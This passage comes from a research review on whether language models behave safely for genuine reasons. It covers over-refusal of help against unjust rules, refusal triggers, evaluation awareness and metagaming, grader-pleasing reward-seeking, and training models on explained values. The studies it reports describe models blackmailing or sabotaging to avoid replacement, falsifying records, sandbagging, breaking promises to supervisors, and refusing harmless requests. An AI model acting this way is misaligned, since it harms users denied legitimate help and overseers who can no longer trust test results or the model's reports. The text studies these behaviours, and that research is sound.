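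However, the favorable results may show that rubrics are easy to satisfy. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones, or a broad list of sensible considerations is enough for a high score. Zhu and Lazar favor a version of the first explanation, in which models learn the relevant moral content early in training. They also say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

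### Rubrics and highlighted phrases

A rubric can include criteria that a highlight can't express. An expert on the care-home request could write "asks whether a doctor has approved this" or "considers the risk of a fall", and give a negative weight to "assumes the worker is malicious". A rubric also doesn't require a particular conclusion. On 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite choices, and the average scores of the two sets of arguments did not differ significantly.

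Other problems carry over from highlights. The philosophers, like the film-review annotators, left out useful evidence, and the results again depended heavily on wording.

The most serious problem is that a rubric, like a highlight, measures how plausible an explanation sounds. A model can mention the doctor, the risk of a fall and the resident's rights, but refuse because of the word "hide". According to *Position* (2026), Snoswell and colleagues found that studies evaluating models' moral justifications usually check for consistency or ask for ratings, and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

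### Refusing to help with unjust rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, compared what models wrote about a request with what the models did. The researchers generated 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly, or deserved an exception. In one of these, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. The control cases had fair rules, which a model should not help anyone evade.

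Across 18 model versions from seven families, models gave usable help with 24.6% of requests involving bad rules and 4.2% of those involving fair ones. The other 75.4% of responses to bad-rule requests count as refusals, although many offered sympathy or suggested legal channels.

The models engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of all responses about bad rules and in 56.5% of the refusals alone. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can often reason about whether a rule deserves obedience, but don't act on that reasoning.

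The true figures are probably lower, because the language model that labeled the responses found engagement more often than two human reviewers did. A response also counted as engaged if it treated the rule's legitimacy as an open question, even if it ended up defending the rule. So a model that engaged and refused had not necessarily recognized that the rule was bad.

Even when a model recognizes this, it may have a good reason to decline. It has only the user's side of the story. A tenant who calls a landlord's rule discriminatory may have left something out, and the model can't ask the landlord. It also has to answer everyone who might send the same message, including people who are lying. The tenant can also lose their home for breaking the rule, even if the rule is unjust.

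Some of the results fit this defense. An automated check found that 57.4% of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past security systems. The models distinguished bad rules from fair ones much better when requests didn't call for such knowledge. The gap in how often they helped was 33.3 percentage points for those requests and 9.2 points for requests that did call for it.

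But even when requests about bad rules needed no dangerous knowledge, the models declined 59.6% of them. The researchers also kept only cases where the message contained the relevant facts and the injustice was meant to be obvious. Caution is therefore a weak defense of these refusals, especially for the GPT-5.4 models, which helped with at most 10.8% of all requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped people evade fair rules 33.5% of the time, so it was more permissive without being much more discerning. Claude and Gemini models did best.

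In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar suggests that the GPT models' behavior probably comes from OpenAI's model specification, which he thinks makes them too deferential to authority. If he is right, they may refuse because their developer told them not to help people break rules. Someone who holds a rule-based view could accept that as the model's reason and blame the developer for the rule. On a harm-based view, it is a wrong reason whenever helping is harmless.

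Researchers could also test whether a model is cautious or refuses blindly by keeping the unjust rule the same and varying details that a cautious adviser would care about, such as how much damage a lie could do or whether the user has documents to support the story. A model that refuses regardless of these details isn't being cautious in any useful sense.

### When reasonable people disagree

Annotators who marked different words in a film review at least agreed on whether the review was positive. People who disagree about hidden medicine may disagree about the answer, the reasons and how much each reason should count, and more careful annotation won't remove those disagreements. Even so, Snoswell and colleagues found that 75% of the studies they surveyed compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, while 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable.

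Snoswell and colleagues recommend shifting toward judging reasonableness and consistency. Lazar describes a reasonable view as one that is well argued and within a socially acceptable range. This standard avoids penalizing a model for siding with a minority of thoughtful people, but someone must still set the limits of the range. In *Blind Refusal*, a language model set them by judging whether a politically moderate, impartial person would see at once that a rule was unjust. The study therefore doesn't cover rules that reasonable people disagree about, which are probably the hardest cases for a developer.

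A single score can also hide the disagreement. *Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning conflicting moral views into one principle, label or number that developers can train on. Averaging rubric scores does this. Someone who thinks the resident's right to refuse outweighs everything else can't tell from an average of 89 whether the model ever gives that right serious weight.

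Agreement is a better basis for deciding what is irrelevant. People who disagree about whether lying to a spouse is ever acceptable can agree that the day of the week doesn't matter. Two experts who checked the details that Kilov, Guyot and colleagues had added to their cases agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. So the part of the old method that carries over best is the mask of forbidden evidence, which becomes a list of facts that should not change the answer.

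Researchers can also test whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other without deciding which values are right. Lazar describes an experiment that used "ladders" of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the one before. For example, a ladder might describe a rescue that saves one person, then five, then fifty. The model repeatedly chose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose the rescue more often as the number of people rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model without assistant training scored 10%. A model with terrible values could still score 100%, but a model that fails the test has no stable set of reasons to evaluate.

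## Cues that can make a language model look safe

A list of facts that should not change a model's answer is useful only if it includes the cues the model responds to. Three kinds of cue could make a model behave safely even if the harm played no part in its response: the wording of a request, signs that the request is a test, and expectations about what a grader will reward.

### Harmless phrases from harmful requests

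In the example of the poisoned coffee, one model refused because of the phrase "without getting caught". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how refusal training links such phrases to refusal. It defines a refusal trigger as the harmless wording left after removing the harmful part of a training request. For example, one training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned it into a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely", then wrote three progressively looser versions, ending with "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

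The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. In a second version of the training, they added harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Wording of the harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and helpful answers |
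|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The third column is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. In the last column, refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training request. This test intervenes on wording, like the altered test sets for text classifiers, but the loosest rewordings also tend to be shorter and vaguer.

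Triggers can't be the whole explanation. After refusal training that included about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests, the model also refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which share almost no wording with requests to commit crimes. Xue and colleagues also found that, in a Llama 2 model, refused requests had activations more similar to those of the triggers than answered requests did, but this correlation doesn't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

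Their repair is more informative. They replaced the 22,000 ordinary requests with 248 triggers paired with helpful answers, and refusals of the math problems fell from 96% to 1%. On a set of harmless requests that models often mistake for harmful ones, refusals fell from almost 100% to 59%. The model also answered between 2% and 8% of harmful requests on three tests, up from at most 1.4%. This too is an intervention, because the researchers changed the training data, but the two sets differ in size and style as well as content. Training on 248 harmless requests unrelated to the triggers would have been a fairer control.

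### Rejecting what the text supports

A safe-sounding answer can also be wrong. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a story about parents choosing between two babysitters, a transgender woman and a man. The parents distrust the one who has been a bad influence on their children. When that babysitter was the man, GPT-5.5 agreed that he was untrustworthy with kids, but when it was the transgender woman, the model answered no and warned against generalizing from gender identity.

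If the parents' opinion doesn't prove anything about either babysitter, that is a reason to answer no both times. The test follows the same logic as HANS.

Deng and colleagues built 2,032 such pairs and call the failure misfired alignment. The misfired alignment rate is the share of pairs a model gets wrong for the stereotyped group, among those it gets right for the other group. They also calculated a bias rate, the share of pairs a model gets wrong for the other group, among those it gets right for the stereotyped group. In a further experiment, they added a sentence before the story about the stereotyped group, using a phrase such as "It is not okay to assume..." followed by the relevant stereotype.

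| Model | Misfired alignment rate | Bias rate | Rise in misfired alignment after the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.6% | 6.4% | 17.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.8% | 19.3% | 64.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7% | 3.6% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 4.4% | 11.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.9% | 1.5% | 4.0 points |

The misfired alignment rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9% across all 25 models, while seven people who answered 512 of the questions had a rate of zero. A model that guessed would also get many pairs half right, so comparing this rate with the bias rate is more informative. Misfired alignment was significantly more common than bias in at least seven models, most of them large. Bias was more common in six others, including Llama 3.2 3B, so their errors are poor evidence of excessive caution about stereotypes.

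Adding the sentence raised the rate in every model. But the researchers added it to only one story in each pair, so some of the increase may have come from extra text of any kind, as it did when Shaw and colleagues put neutral stories before moral questions. A model could also reasonably treat the sentence as a hint about how to answer. Adding an unrelated warning of the same length would help separate these explanations.

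Deng and colleagues also looked inside several open-weight models. The answer the story supports emerged in the middle layers, and the last layers suppressed it. Switching off a few attention heads recovered much of the lost accuracy. A comparison with the same models before instruction training suggests the training introduced the suppression.

### Moral content and the word "morally"

Finding the components that change a model's moral answer does not show what those components respond to. With the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component might respond to the moral content, the request for a judgment of someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

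Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used 227 pairs of short phrases to separate moral differences from other kinds of difference. In the moral pairs, one version was morally worse, such as mocking a crying child instead of comforting it. Other pairs differed by a non-moral standard, such as prudence or etiquette, and a third group described things or situations without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs. The researchers then showed each pair to 14 open-weight models with and without the word "morally".

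For each pair, they copied one attention head's output from the better version into the worse one, or the reverse, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They had already found the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. If those heads handled moral content, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence or manners. If the heads responded to the cue word "morally", their share should depend on whether the prompt contained it.

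These heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs about conduct when the word was present, and 0.90 times when it was absent. The heads therefore seem to respond to whether conduct meets almost any standard. They also responded to phrases that described something good or bad happening to a person, with nobody's conduct at issue. On another benchmark, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for randomly chosen heads.

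The features that sparse autoencoders had picked out as moral responded mostly to the word "morally". A developer who saw such a feature activate during a refusal could easily mistake its response to a word for a moral reason. The models represented the difference between moral and other standards, since they named the right standard for 81% to 92% of prompts. But removing the internal signal for this difference weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

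A model that judges theft and rudeness with the same mechanism isn't using a wrong reason, and people may do something similar. The result is a reason to be careful with labels, but it comes from fairly small models that completed short phrases, so larger models answering real requests may work differently.

### Signs of a test

A safety test may contain cues that lead a model to behave well, just as the horse Clever Hans stopped tapping in response to cues from his questioner. For example, tests of whether an AI agent will blackmail someone often involve an implausible company, an email containing material for blackmail, and an imminent shutdown.

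Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, in testing before its 2025 release, the model said it suspected a test, or refused because of that suspicion, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. In one, the model refused to change system settings partly because it could edit configuration files without anyone's involvement, which is normal in some real jobs. In separate tests by AISI, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. When asked directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models, so it had probably become more inclined to mention being tested rather than better at recognizing tests.

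Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced similar remarks through the training of OpenAI's o3. The share of its responses to safety tests that mentioned a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage that trained its abilities, before any safety training and without practice on safety tests. It never made such remarks on tests of ability. However, the broader habit of reasoning about monitoring and scoring, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, also increased on ability tests, and longer reasoning didn't explain the increase.

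Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave honestly, in at least some cases, when its reasoning showed strong awareness that it was being tested. This is a correlation, and an absurd scenario could make a model both suspect a test and act more cautiously. In several tests, o3 often reasoned about being graded but still took the forbidden action at a high rate, so suspicion and caution don't always go together.

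Training can change metagaming and misconduct together. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of o3's responses at the end of its ability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the first result might mean that the model learned better reasons or that it learned to stop writing down the bad ones.

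Højmark and colleagues add that earlier work with Apollo, which some of them took part in, provided causal evidence. That 2025 study examined anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from secretly pursuing goals of their own, and found that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. Højmark and colleagues say that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

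### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, researchers can try to remove that awareness and see what changes. Anthropic did this with steering, which adds or subtracts a vector in the model's activations while it runs. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the vectors came from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real, and from sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations.

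Steering Sonnet 4.5 to treat its situation as real sometimes increased misconduct, by an amount that depended on the scenario and the steering vector. When it misbehaved, the model usually went along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario, and it showed little sign of pursuing its own goals. Even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 by Anthropic's measures. Test awareness therefore seems to explain part, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

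The conclusion depends on what the vectors changed. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary credited to Smith, AISI repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. Vectors made from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book was placed, changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as the vectors meant to suppress awareness. If so, the change in behavior can't be attributed to awareness, just as Shrestha and colleagues couldn't attribute a gain in accuracy to human annotations once random regions raised it equally.

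*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering made the model write code during an evaluation as it would in deployment. Steering can therefore remove the effect of evaluation awareness when researchers know what that effect is, which is a reason to keep using the method. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering several open-weight models toward or away from test awareness also changed their safety behavior. The effect differed between models, so it is risky to apply a result from one to another.

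Awareness of being tested is harder to deal with when a model doesn't mention it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in scenarios like the blackmail one, so developers who only discard responses that mention a test may miss the problem. It also found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

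More recent evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen "only modest behavioral effects".

### Pleasing the grader

Grading can influence a model even if the model doesn't identify its situation as a test. In reinforcement learning, the part of training that relies on scored responses, a model can score well by working out what the grader (a program or another model) rewards and producing it.

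Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that is honest because its developer wants honesty gets the same score as one that is honest to score well with the grader, so training does not favor the first over the second. More training examples don't help as long as the grader rewards the right behavior in all of them and the reward-seeker correctly predicts that it will. Good conduct in training is therefore weak evidence about why a model behaves well, for much the same reason that good accuracy on Caruana and colleagues' test records was weak evidence about the asthma rule.

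Penalizing bad conduct may help less than hoped. It might make honesty one of the model's values, or it might only train the model to satisfy this particular grader's checks for honesty.

To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents never described what models did, so the copies couldn't just imitate an example.

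Changing only the belief about the grader had not worked in earlier trials. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style tended to assume that users and developers liked it too, so it could have adopted the style to please any of them. Giving the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences removes that ambiguity.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The test used versions of o3 from an early and a late stage of its capability training, without safety training.

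| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the late stage, the rate stayed close to its level before the fine-tuning in the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. It changed much more in the copy that believed the opposite, which kept its promise 91% of the time even though, according to the documents, the leadership wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested only that second copy would probably have called it honest.

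For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used a measure that works better when rates are near 0% or 100%. If R₁ is the rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and R₂ is the rate when the grader wants the opposite, the gap is

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

For the promises, the gap is about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late, so the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at first and by about 68 later.

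The researchers ran similar comparisons with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four stages of training, the late o3 models favored the grader's preference more strongly than the early ones did, whether it conflicted with that of users, the leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed much less over training, which makes it unlikely that the later models were simply more easily influenced by the documents.

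They also validated the method on models with known aims. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified the aims of the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing copies on all four tests, but that of the user-pleasing copy on only one, perhaps because its training had been less successful. Another laboratory, Redwood Research, had trained a copy to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tasks' tests. That copy shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

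This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run. It doesn't establish how often the released o3, which had further training, seeks reward. Most of the tasks were also short coding problems. The fine-tuning may also have had side effects. Both early copies broke fewer promises than the original model, probably because all the documents discussed honesty so much.

Reading a model's chain of thought can miss cases where the model acts to suit a grader. On tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 models acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42% of responses but wrote about graders in only 30% to 32%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

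The kind of grader a model expects may also affect its behavior. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to make a vector for expecting an automated grader instead of a human one, and found that steering a model with it made the model behave worse. A reader who repeated the experiment reported in the post's comments that the vector raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random vector raised it to 24. This is rough evidence that the expectation had an effect beyond the disturbance caused by steering itself.

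### Noticing a test and acting well anyway

A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't by itself show that it behaved safely for the wrong reason. The model may still have refused to blackmail anyone because blackmail is wrong, just as a driver who stops at a red light after noticing a police car might have stopped anyway. Suspicion can even be part of a good reason, since it is sensible to be careful with an implausible request that might be a trick.

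Anthropic also suggests that noticing a test may bring a model's ethical principles to mind. A driver who sees the police car may likewise pay more attention to pedestrians. This is more innocent than pretending to be good, but it is still a problem for predicting behavior in real use, where the model has no such reminder.

Three changes would help distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that refuses a harmful request in a test.

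| Change | The model refuses because of the harm | Noticing the test reminds it of its principles | It refuses to please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops suspecting a test | Still refuses | May comply | May comply |
| It believes the grader rewards complying | Still refuses | Still refuses | Complies |
| The request becomes harmless but still looks like a test | Helps | Helps | Does whatever it thinks the grader wants |

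The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 made the first change, which by itself can't distinguish the second explanation from the third. The contrastive documents made the second change, and the late o3 model behaved as predicted in the last column. Researchers would need to make both changes to the same model. They would also need the third change to detect a model that refuses everything.

These changes are difficult to make, because telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants can backfire. In Højmark and colleagues' trials, one model took such a statement for a trap, and another sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that. When the change is to the signs of a test, making the test look real avoids this problem and the side effects of steering. UK AISI built a simulated coding job whose records none of the models it tested could reliably tell from real ones. Giving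 a model the same harmful request in this simulation and in an obvious test would show whether the signs of a test affect its answer, provided nothing else about the two settings gives it a reason to treat the request differently.

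## Training language models on reasons for safe behavior

If training rewards safe replies regardless of the reasons behind them, a language model may learn to give them because of a trigger phrase, signs that it is being tested or a guess about the grader. Developers have therefore also tried to train models on reasons, either by supplying good ones, much as Zaidan and colleagues' annotators did in earlier work on classifiers, or by penalizing bad ones, as Ross and colleagues did with their loss function for classifiers.

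### Deliberative alignment

Developers used to apply their safety rules only when deciding which replies to reward. The model never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method, which Guan and colleagues developed, for teaching a model the text of the rules and how to apply them in its chain of thought. It has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
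2. Show a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by a reply.
3. Have a grader model that knows the rules filter out poor examples.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the grader scores the model's replies.

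In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model, o1, decodes the request in its chain of thought, writes that the user is trying to trick it, cites the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the written reasons contributed. OpenAI later used the same method for the anti-scheming training described earlier.

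In the fifth step, the grader doesn't see the chain of thought. Halstead and Westover argue that this favors a model willing to lie about how it reached an answer, because the model can describe whatever process the grader would prefer and the grader can't always tell that the description is false. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental finding, but it concerns the same problem that Højmark and colleagues studied, which is that a model can learn the rules thoroughly and use them mainly to predict the grader.

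### Explaining good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared examples of good conduct that came with little explanation to examples that came with much more. The tests gave Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an agent, a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had passed up the unethical option. Training on these lowered the rate at which the model chose the unethical option to 15%, a surprisingly small improvement given how closely the examples resembled the tests.

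They then regenerated the replies with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. In the new transcripts, the model still avoided misconduct but more often discussed its ethics and values instead of simply ignoring the opportunity. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

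A third dataset looked quite different from the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, breaking a norm or evading oversight would help the user with a reasonable goal. The table measures training text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
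| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognize the test scenarios, a doubt that also arose about BERT after it was trained on HANS templates.

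Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the model gives the user. They turned off the separate chain of thought in all these datasets. The experiment therefore shows that training a model on explained behavior changes how it behaves, but not that its explanations describe what now determines its choices.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of everything else that changed with them. In one published transcript, the model with the added instruction plans to document the situation openly and raise its objection through proper channels, so the example contains better conduct as well as better reasons. The advice dataset has the same difficulty. In its last step, Claude compared each reply with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the reply. Without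 that step, misconduct was 19%. The rewriting clearly mattered, but it could have improved the advice itself, its tone or its justification.

They also added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations, where the tools were never useful, and made the developer's instructions more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the misconduct tests, though neither change involved reasons. Variety in the training data can evidently help by itself, and explained examples may also be more varied than unexplained ones.

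### Teaching the reasons first

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one test, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude.

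The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter. Many showed characters setting healthy boundaries or handling self-criticism, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so a model can learn what its developer wants it to value without fully treating those values as its own.

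In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the content of a reason matters. A model specification is a developer's statement of how a model should behave. Li and colleagues first trained a model on generated documents that discuss the specification, then on examples of the behavior.

A simple demonstration used examples that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One version of a small Llama model was first trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both were then trained on the same cheese examples. Afterward, the first model favored affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

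This experiment is the language-model counterpart of Ross and colleagues' colored-squares experiment. In both, the examples were compatible with two rules, and changing the extra information changed which rule the model learned. A general benefit from more training text couldn't explain why the two language models learned different rules, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from the content of a reason, at least for harmless preferences.

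Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct. Their specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why "the end justifies the means" is a poor argument for a model with little information about its situation. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were ordinary conversations, but the tests put the model in charge of a company's email. There it found that it might be replaced and that it could leak information or endanger an employee to prevent this.

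| Model | Before | Examples with a chain of thought | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The training in the middle column follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but omits its reinforcement learning, so it isn't a test of OpenAI's full method. With far more examples, this supervised training also brought Qwen3-32B's misconduct close to zero. Training on documents alone or examples alone did much worse than combining them.

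### More reasons or more rules

The researchers next asked whether a specification has to explain its rules. They wrote three versions with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each one, and the third added many detailed subrules to match the second's length. They used the same amount of training text for each version.

Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Some of the second version's improvement may therefore have come from describing the desired behavior in more detail, which the subrules also did, so it doesn't prove that models need to be given the reason for a rule.

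But subrules tell the model what to do in more situations, and on the rule-based view of the care-home request, a valid rule is itself a good reason. The third specification controls for length and for explanation, and its success doesn't show whether equally long but irrelevant additions would have helped.

Explanations did help in one respect, by making models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. One would hope for this result, because a rule is harder to twist if its purpose is clear.

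### When the examples disagree with the reason

Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how firmly such reasons hold in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a job in which a model chooses a ship and crew for a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. They trained a control model on the same amount of unrelated text.

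All the models then trained on examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model earlier trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one earlier trained on text about profit chose the most profitable option 92% of the time. This confirms the cheese result with a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens about it. A taught reason seems to guide the model's behavior when the examples leave the choice open, but a few contrary examples can outweigh it.

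In conversation, this model still recited and endorsed the charter about as much as before. A developer who asked about its values would have received a reassuring answer, even though the model usually did not follow those values in its work.

In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Both the control model and the one first trained on the charter learned those five. For the other two, which only the documents covered, training on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. This is convincing because the control model's training on the same amount of unrelated text didn't have the effect. But the improvement is much too small for a rule that a developer needs a model to follow, and it shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with general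 descriptions.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. A Gemma 4 model that had read the charter followed it 34% more often than the control model after supervised training on the ambiguous examples, but only 8% more often after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. When the model wrote a chain of thought, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose profit.

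Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which agreed with the constitution, whereas Baines and colleagues' rewarded choices that fit two motives equally well. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Baines and colleagues' result suggests that even a small share of such tasks could matter, although they caution that companies' methods may differ from theirs.

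### Leaving out the refusal sentence

Many refusals in training data begin with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and then explain why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look risky, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

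The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest and OKTest contain the harmless requests, and MaliciousInstruct contains harmful ones.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% |
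| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |

Training on reasons alone made the model much better at recognizing harmless requests but slightly less safe. On another set of harmful requests, it answered 2%, the same share as the model trained on refusal sentences with reasons.

The second row contains the same reasons as the last row, but they did not help the model when they came after a stock refusal. A language model writes its reply in order, so it has already refused by the time it reaches the reason. The reason then only justifies the refusal, as the highlights did when annotators were given a label and marked evidence for it.

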